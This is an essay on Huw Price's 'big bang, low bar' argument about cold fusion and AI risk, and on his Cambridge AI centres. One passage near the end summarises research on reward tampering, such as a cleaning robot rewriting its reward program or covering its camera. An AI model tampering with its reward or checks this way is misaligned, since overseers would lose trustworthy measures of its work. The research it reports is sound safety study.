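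Coyne was right to distrust Rossi, but his Nobel Prize argument is weaker than it looks, because individual scientists and society have different stakes in the research. Suppose cold fusion has a 1 per cent chance of being real. A young chemist would be sensible to avoid it, since working on it will almost certainly mean losing several years and some reputation. The same 1 per cent chance could still make the research an excellent investment for society. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that later took up the subject, said others who had tried it considered it "a career ender".

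The failed replications are a more serious objection. Messinger and colleagues reply that most of the 1989 experiments were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy them. This is a good argument against dismissing the claim within weeks. But it is also a criticism of Fleischmann and Pons, and their supporters had plenty of time to publish a better procedure. In 2021 ARPA-E, an American agency that funds speculative energy research and was sympathetic to the field, said there was still no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.

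### The bets

Most of Price's critics accepted his principle but thought cold fusion was far too improbable for the principle to apply. In March 2019, in an essay for the website 3 Quarks Daily, he suggested a probability threshold of 5 per cent. He thought this was generous to the critics, since nobody would ignore a 1 in 20 chance of interesting new physics, let alone of carbon-free energy.

Price later cited a 2004 US Department of Energy review to support his view that the field met the threshold. One of the 18 reviewers found the evidence for nuclear reactions completely convincing, and a third of them found it at least somewhat convincing. Price noted that one in 18 is more than 5 per cent. But the share of reviewers who believe something is not the probability that it is true. The review better supports a more modest claim, that critics who hadn't studied the experiments should have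 been less certain.

Several of the critics had bet against him at long odds. The bet concerned two inventors, Rossi and Robert Godes, whose company Brillouin Energy was developing a reactor in Berkeley. Price would win if, after three years, at least one of them had produced "fairly convincing evidence" that his technology generated substantially more heat than its electrical and chemical inputs could explain. The bet defined "fairly convincing" as more than 50 per cent credence. Three judges would settle any disagreement about the outcome, and the proceeds would go to research on existential risk.

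Rossi's year-long test ended in 2016 with a glowing report from its appointed assessor. His backer, Industrial Heat, was unconvinced and declined to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. Price went to Stockholm that November to see the latest E-Cat and was unimpressed. In the 2019 essay he conceded defeat on Rossi and mentioned evidence of dishonesty. But he still thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had what it claimed, based on three reports by a tester at the research institute SRI International. In mid-2019 the judges, all physicists, ruled that neither inventor had reached 50 per cent, so Price lost the bet.

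Losing the bets does not refute the rule, which concerns whether the whole field deserves attention. The bets were only about whether either of two companies would have a convincing device within three years. Similarly, a doctor who follows Douglas's advice will find that most suspected heart attacks are something else. According to Price, the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that cold fusion met the lower standard of deserving attention.

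The result does count against Price's judgement of the evidence. Anyone who uses the rule needs a reasonable estimate of *p*, because someone who overestimates it as much as Price did can make almost any favourite subject meet a low threshold. He had been hopeful about Rossi and confident about Brillouin. In his 2022 paper he gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that planned a commercial boiler for 2023. Four years later Messinger and colleagues still described a working prototype as something that Clean Planet or another group might release.

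Just before the bets were settled, news came out that Google had been quietly funding its own search for cold fusion. It spent about $10 million on some 12 projects involving around 30 researchers. The team reported in *Nature* that they had found no excess heat or other evidence of cold fusion. They thought continued scepticism was justified, but they did not rule the effect out because they had not managed to create all the conditions that might be necessary.

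Price was delighted that Google had looked at all, and for reasons much like his own. The search was sensible by his rule, but its failure should also lower the estimate of *p*, at least a little. Messinger and colleagues mostly explain the result away by arguing that Google's experiments weren't exact replications either.

The Google project is better evidence for the reputation trap than for cold fusion. Its results were negative, yet other funders became more willing to support the field. The European Union mentioned Google's work when it described a new project worth almost €4 million, and Gotzmer's Navy group said the *Nature* paper had prompted their work. ARPA-E later provided about $10 million for eight projects. Google's reputation had made cold fusion easier to support, and Price and Rees wanted Cambridge's reputation to do the same for existential risk.

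Price is now more confident about the science than he was in 2015. He and his co-authors think it highly probable that the early critics dismissed some interesting new science, though they are less sure that it will lead to a useful source of energy. The paper discloses that Messinger and Metzler belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price wanted a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that nobody had an excuse to forget the rule. In 2022 he tried "High stakes/low bar". The following year he settled on a catchier version and applied it to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023).

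His target was an editorial published in *Nature* that summer, which told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The editors called the talk "fearmongering" and suggested that it helped technology companies by drawing attention away from real problems. In his 2022 paper, Price had already blamed *Nature* for helping to damage cold fusion's reputation. He and Matthew Connolly first answered the editorial in a July 2023 preprint, which led to a letter in the journal that October. Price then developed the argument alone.

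AI risk was no longer in much of a reputation trap by then. Politicians were discussing it in the White House and Downing Street, and Price stressed that leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were worried. *Nature* complained that the subject got too much attention. Price therefore needed the argument about the consequences of error much more than the one about mavericks.

His main comparison was with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but gave way after NASA officials said they were appalled.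 NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100.

The story is a good warning against despising experts who bring bad news, but it is less useful as a guide to AI. Boisjoly's team had helped to design the part, knew how it could fail and had data on cold seals, whereas nobody has comparable data on AGI. Such stories are also a biased sample, because people remember the ignored warnings that came true and forget the launches that engineers delayed unnecessarily.

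Price then suggested commercial aviation as a better safety standard for AI than the shuttle. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offered this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

The risk of a single flight is different from the risk of aviation as a whole, which has serious accidents every year. People accept those accidents because each one kills at most a few hundred. Price does not specify what would count as one flight for AI. If the whole development of AGI counts as one flight, the limit is a total risk of 1 in 10 million. If each new model counts as a flight and companies release a thousand a year, the same limit allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction every year, or about 1 per cent over a century, which few people would call safe.

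The aviation figure and the slogan also concern different decisions. The figure is a limit on the risk people should accept when they build something, whereas "low bar" describes when they should start paying attention. As with the suspicious packages of 2012, a small risk can justify research without justifying a halt to AI development. For a halt, *C* in the formula would have to include all the benefits people gave up. Price's point about islands applies here, because a cure or an energy source that AI might have provided is also a good thing people could miss out on.

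This helps with his most controversial claim, that the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the risk. He was saying that they needed to be extremely sure, not that they were wrong. In his view, *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for such certainty. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives him some support, since it reports that hardly any scholarly publications had developed the sceptics' case rigorously.

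*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) places the burden of proof on those who warn of the risk. It criticises recent versions of the argument that AI systems would seek power, and contends that the unprecedented level of international concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. Weak evidence can be enough to justify a research grant, and Price is right that ridicule is a bad response to it. Expensive laws need stronger evidence, and his slogan doesn't remove that need.

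### Where the rule runs out

Price answered two objections in the journal version, *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). One was that AI risk lacks the objective probabilities available to engineers. He replied that the *Challenger* team had no large trials to draw on either, and that risk managers often have to use rough expert judgements. His reply is fair, though his record on cold fusion shows how rough such judgements can be.

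The other objection was "Pascal's mugging", the worry that someone could win any argument with a sufficiently terrible story, however improbable. Price thought this reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, where the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny". His reply is effective, but it makes the slogan less important. If experts really think there is a substantial chance of disaster, the risk would clear quite a high bar, and the argument should be about whether they are right.

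Attention is also limited. If a thousand fringe claims each deserved a £1 million study by the threshold formula, the studies would cost £1 billion. Many of the claims would have enormous stakes, because anyone can add a prediction of catastrophe to a theory. A funder has to rank them by what each pound is likely to achieve, which a threshold can't do. Price's practical advice was to keep near-term and long-term AI research together, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation, but this doesn't help a funder choose between AI and the other 999 claims.

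The rule also provides no practical stopping point. In principle, each failed search lowers *p*, and the work should end when another study is no longer worth its cost. But if *L* is the loss of all humanity, *p* would have to become absurdly small first. A better test is whether the next study could change anybody's mind. ARPA-E tried to design its cold fusion programme this way by paying for experiments that would either produce a repeatable nuclear effect or give strong grounds for ruling one out. Such an experiment is harder to design for AGI, because good behaviour by today's systems is limited evidence about more capable ones.

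## The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2015 to 2021

Price ran the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence for five years, and it tried to keep near-term and long-term AI research together, as he advised others to do in 2023. The centre was funded by the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports academic research. The Trust had invited universities to compete with proposals for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh developed one at CSER with help from CRASSH. Trinity College's *Pioneering intelligent futures* reports that the competition produced four new centres. In December 2015 the university announced that Cambridge's would receive £10 million over ten years.

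CFI's annual budget was less than twice what CSER received each year from its Templeton grant. The length of the Leverhulme grant probably mattered more than its annual size, because CSER had once struggled to pay for a single postdoctoral researcher. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected CFI to create about ten postdoctoral posts and hoped a decade of funding would let talented people plan lasting careers in the field.

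CSER studied many kinds of risk, and its work on AI concentrated on catastrophe. CFI would study only AI, but would look at the benefits as well as the dangers, and at problems that were already pressing, such as autonomous weapons. The two centres were separate, although Price was academic director of both for a while.

Cambridge had three partners, with Bostrom leading the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Price's deputy in Cambridge was Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed on as CSER's Executive Director, and CFI hired Stephen Cave for the equivalent job. Cave had a Cambridge doctorate in philosophy and had worked as a British diplomat, according to XPRIZE's *Stephen Cave*.

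### The launch

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking, which the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* prints in full. Hawking joked that people spend a lot of time studying history, which is mostly the history of stupidity, so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve. He said AI might help to end disease and poverty and repair some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. It might also bring powerful autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for the few to oppress the many, or it could develop a will that conflicted with humanity's. He said nobody yet knew whether powerful AI would be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity.

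Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI research at the University of Sussex and a member of CFI's advisory board, warned that AI's limitations posed "grave dangers given uncritical use". Hawking's machine with a will of its own would have to be extremely capable, whereas Boden was describing machines that are less capable than their users believe. Her warning applies to a hospital that relies on a bad diagnostic program, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

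Price called the creation of machine intelligence "a once-in-a-planet's-lifetime event" and said CFI's aim was to build a broad community to make the best of it. This was the same "academic engineering" he had described as his role at CSER.

### What CFI studied

The centre began with seven projects for its first three years. They appear to have been science and value, responsible innovation, value alignment, kinds of intelligence, autonomous weapons, agents and persons, and trust and transparency. Adrian Weller, a Cambridge machine learning researcher, led the trust and transparency project, which dealt with whether people can understand and rely on an algorithm's decisions. By the time Price wrote the article *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* for a newsletter of European philosophers of science, the centre had ten projects, including one on AI and democracy. Each had an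 academic leader, and most employed at least one postdoctoral researcher. Price called the projects the "root structure" of the new community because they also helped to recruit people from other fields.

"Agents and persons" examined what sort of agent an AI system might become, and how that could change people's sense of what it means to be a person. One strand looked for lessons in corporations and nations, familiar examples of non-human agents. A company can own property and be sued, for instance, although nobody thinks it has feelings. In *Living with AI*, a 2018 article for a Cambridge magazine, Price and the philosopher Karina Vold asked whether an AI that was reliably aligned with human values would eventually have to police those values. A system powerful enough to stop people from doing anything disastrous could also stop them from doing much else, so people might have to give up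 some autonomy to be safe.

Kanta Dihal, Sarah Dillon, Cave and Beth Singler worked on Global AI Narratives, a project about how different cultures imagine intelligent machines, which had its own grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. In August 2020 the project held a workshop on the Chinese classics with the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing. According to the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, Dihal explained there that much of the earlier research had relied on English-language sources. Cave also co-edited a history of imaginative thinking about intelligent machines, which Oxford University Press published that year. Price had tried in 2012 to separate his argument from films about hostile robots, but the narratives researchers treated such stories as evidence of what people hope for and fear, which could affect what they are willing to build or regulate.

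### The Machinocene

In the month of the launch, Price published a short essay in Aeon, *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016). The title plays on "Anthropocene", a name for the present age of human influence on the planet. He thought his readers' grandchildren, or their grandchildren, might live in an age shaped more by machines.

People had speculated about thinking machines for generations, so Price had to explain why they should act now. He argued that researchers had made real progress in understanding how intelligence works, in both brains and computers, and that AI had become useful enough to attract huge investment, which would probably keep growing. He was also more definite about timing than he had been in 2012, writing that most AI specialists thought human-level AI was more likely than not within the century.

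He added that people had to get the transition right the first time, since they would not be "coming this way again" unless a calamity set civilisation back. This is true of the transition as a whole, but most of the decisions within it are easier to correct. Developers release a model, find faults in it and fix them in the next one. The warning is best kept for mistakes that would leave nobody able to correct them.

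Tallinn, who had given Price the seat belt analogy, now supplied another. If humanity were setting out into space in a fleet of giant ships, people would need to know that the ships were safe and controllable and that everybody on board had food and a place to live. They would also need to know where they were going. Price thought that most discussion of AI dealt with the equivalent of life on board, namely safety and relatively short-term effects such as those on jobs. He considered this work crucial but not enough, because hardly anyone had tried to map the possible futures or work out how to steer towards the good ones.

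Companies and governments make their own decisions about AI, whereas a fleet normally has a commander. People also want very different futures, while the passengers in Price's example seem to agree on what a paradise would look like. Price recognised part of the problem when he wrote that the task was too large for any one institution, corporation or nation. He was encouraged that thousands of researchers and others had signed an open letter calling for AI to be safe and beneficial, and that five large technology companies had formed the Partnership on AI. But the investment that made the subject urgent also gave those companies a reason to race each other, because each can gain by moving a little faster than the rest even if they all want AI to turn out well.

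The essay is more hopeful than the one Price wrote with Tallinn in 2012. He still thought that some regions of the map were dangerous, but he wrote more about choosing a good future than about surviving a bad one. His new job probably contributed to this change, since the director of a centre for studying the benefits of AI has to discuss them. The new focus also made his task harder. Almost everybody wants to avoid extinction, so he and Tallinn hadn't needed to say much in 2012 about what a good future would be. Price continued to worry about the danger, as his 2023 reply to *Nature* shows.

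### Present harms and future machines

Many people who worked on AI thought that concern about superintelligence was misplaced. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng doubted that anybody could do useful work on the problem yet, and compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

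Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who helped run Price's centres, replied to the first complaint in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people choose now could significantly affect what happens much later. For example, if courts get used to sentencing people with the help of software that nobody can explain, it will be harder to insist that more powerful systems be explainable. They also thought that people working on privacy or bias could learn from the forecasts and contingency plans of those who studied the long term.

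Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, doubted that the distinction was much use in the first place. Carina Prunkl worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Jess Whittlestone at CFI. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mix up four separate matters:

- how advanced the AI systems are
- how far in the future their effects lie
- how certain those effects are
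- how extreme they could be

Simple software already in use might have very long-lasting effects, for instance by entrenching inequality or changing what people expect of privacy. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such cases, and both concentrated on them. They described CFI's work as covering a wide range of technologies and timescales, and the work of the AI Now Institute in New York as focused firmly on current systems and immediate effects.

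They also gave the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, whose argument against Bostrom showed this confusion. Etzioni had cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. The two men actually disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and practical in the meantime.

The two kinds of research overlap, but they may still compete for money. A funder who can support only one project may have to choose between auditing parole software and studying superintelligence. Research on transparency could help with both, so it is easy to defend against Crawford's complaint, unlike more abstract work on superintelligence. CFI's own grant is a poor example of such competition, because the Leverhulme Trust was looking for ambitious research of many kinds. Without CFI, its £10 million would more likely have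 gone to another subject than to work on algorithmic bias.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder version of the complaint. It accepts that long-term risks are serious, but argues that the outsized attention to AGI weakens the governance of powerful systems that already exist. *Bridging the gap* suggests working together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. For example, someone worried about bias and someone worried about extinction could both want independent testing of AI models.

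Price took on some near-term work himself in January 2019, when he joined the first board of the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. The Nuffield Foundation had set up the institute with £5 million over five years to make data and AI work for people and society. The other initial board members were Alix Dunn, a social entrepreneur, Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute and Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*, the board led the institute's strategy and helped to choose what it investigated.

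### Decision theory

Price's own research connected with AI through decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally when the outcome is uncertain. He helped establish the conference series Decision Theory and the Future of AI, which met in Cambridge in 2017, Munich in 2018 and Canberra in 2019. The pandemic prevented a fourth meeting, planned for Beijing.

Liu, Hartmann and Price (2021) explained in their *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* why the two subjects belong together. Software already helps to decide what news people see and who gets parole, and decision theory provides the standards for judging such decisions. They asked what a rational decision is, how to train machines to make one and how to make the reasoning clear to people. They also valued the field's mix of philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists, which made it a good place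 to build the community that Price wanted.

More fundamentally, decision theory matters to AI because anyone who builds an artificial agent has to give it some way of choosing, and decision theorists disagree about the right one. Their standard test is Newcomb's problem. A closed box contains either £1 million or nothing, and an open box contains £1,000. You may take only the closed box, or both. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if not.

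Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box:

- closed box only: 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000

It therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. The money is already there or not, and if *q* is the probability that it is there, the sums are:

- closed box only: *q* × £1,000,000
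- both boxes: *q* × £1,000,000 + £1,000

Taking both is £1,000 better whatever *q* is. Such predictors are rare in human life, but a computer program is much easier to predict because somebody can run a copy of it beforehand.

*Decision Theory and the Future of AI*, the resulting special issue of the philosophy journal *Synthese*, contains seven papers. Price edited it with Yang Liu of Cambridge and Stephan Hartmann of Munich but wrote none of the papers. In one, Caspar Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. The agent uses a decision theory to choose its action, and the overseer uses one to calculate the score. Oesterheld shows that the situation determines which of the two theories describes the agent's behaviour, so a designer cannot predict that behaviour from the agent's own decision theory alone.

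Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and two colleagues studied "reward tampering". Developers often train an AI agent by rewarding it for success, and a capable agent might find it easier to interfere with the reward than to do the job. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could rewrite the program that awards the points, or cover the camera. Everitt and his colleagues used diagrams of cause and effect to work out when an agent would have a reason to do either, and described design principles that together remove the reason. Price had not explained in 2013 how people trying to build a helpful machine could end up with a dangerous one, and their work gives a fairly precise account of one way this could happen. It is also a partial answer to Ng, since they could analyse the problem without waiting for AGI.

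### Working with China

The cancelled Beijing conference was part of a longer effort to work with Chinese institutions. Price gave the keynote when Peking University opened its Centre for Philosophy and the Future of Humanity in November 2018, and the following July he and Liu organised a workshop on trust between cultures in AI. On 4 November 2019 he and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing. Officials from the British embassy and China's Ministry of Science and Technology attended. Price said that China would be a leader in developing AI, and that its voice would be as important as others in discussing the effects.

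ChinUK, as its founders called it, was more modest than the word "centre" suggests. Its listed activities are joint workshops, talks, a series of translations and a 2020 paper on the barriers to cooperation across cultures. This is useful scholarly work, and it fits the Machinocene essay's point that no nation could handle AI alone, but agreement between governments or rival companies is much harder to get. Price was co-director until 2021, and Ó hÉigeartaigh now shares the job with Zeng.

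### CFI after Price

Price stepped down as CFI's Academic Director in October 2021 and became chair of its Strategy Group. Cave is now Academic Director. He also co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cambridge launched in November 2023 to bring together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CFI's Executive Director is Rachel Adams, according to the Institute's announcement *Dr Rachel Adams*. She founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which works on fairer and more inclusive AI governance.

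Some people at the centre are still interested in much more advanced machines. In 2026 Google DeepMind appointed Henry Shevlin, CFI's Associate Director, to work on machine consciousness, human-AI relationships and readiness for AGI, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*.

The ten-year Leverhulme grant, counted from the launch, was due to run out in October 2026. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to build longer-lasting funding on top of it. In July 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed CFI among its centres and was reporting on its members' work with a European Union scientific panel.
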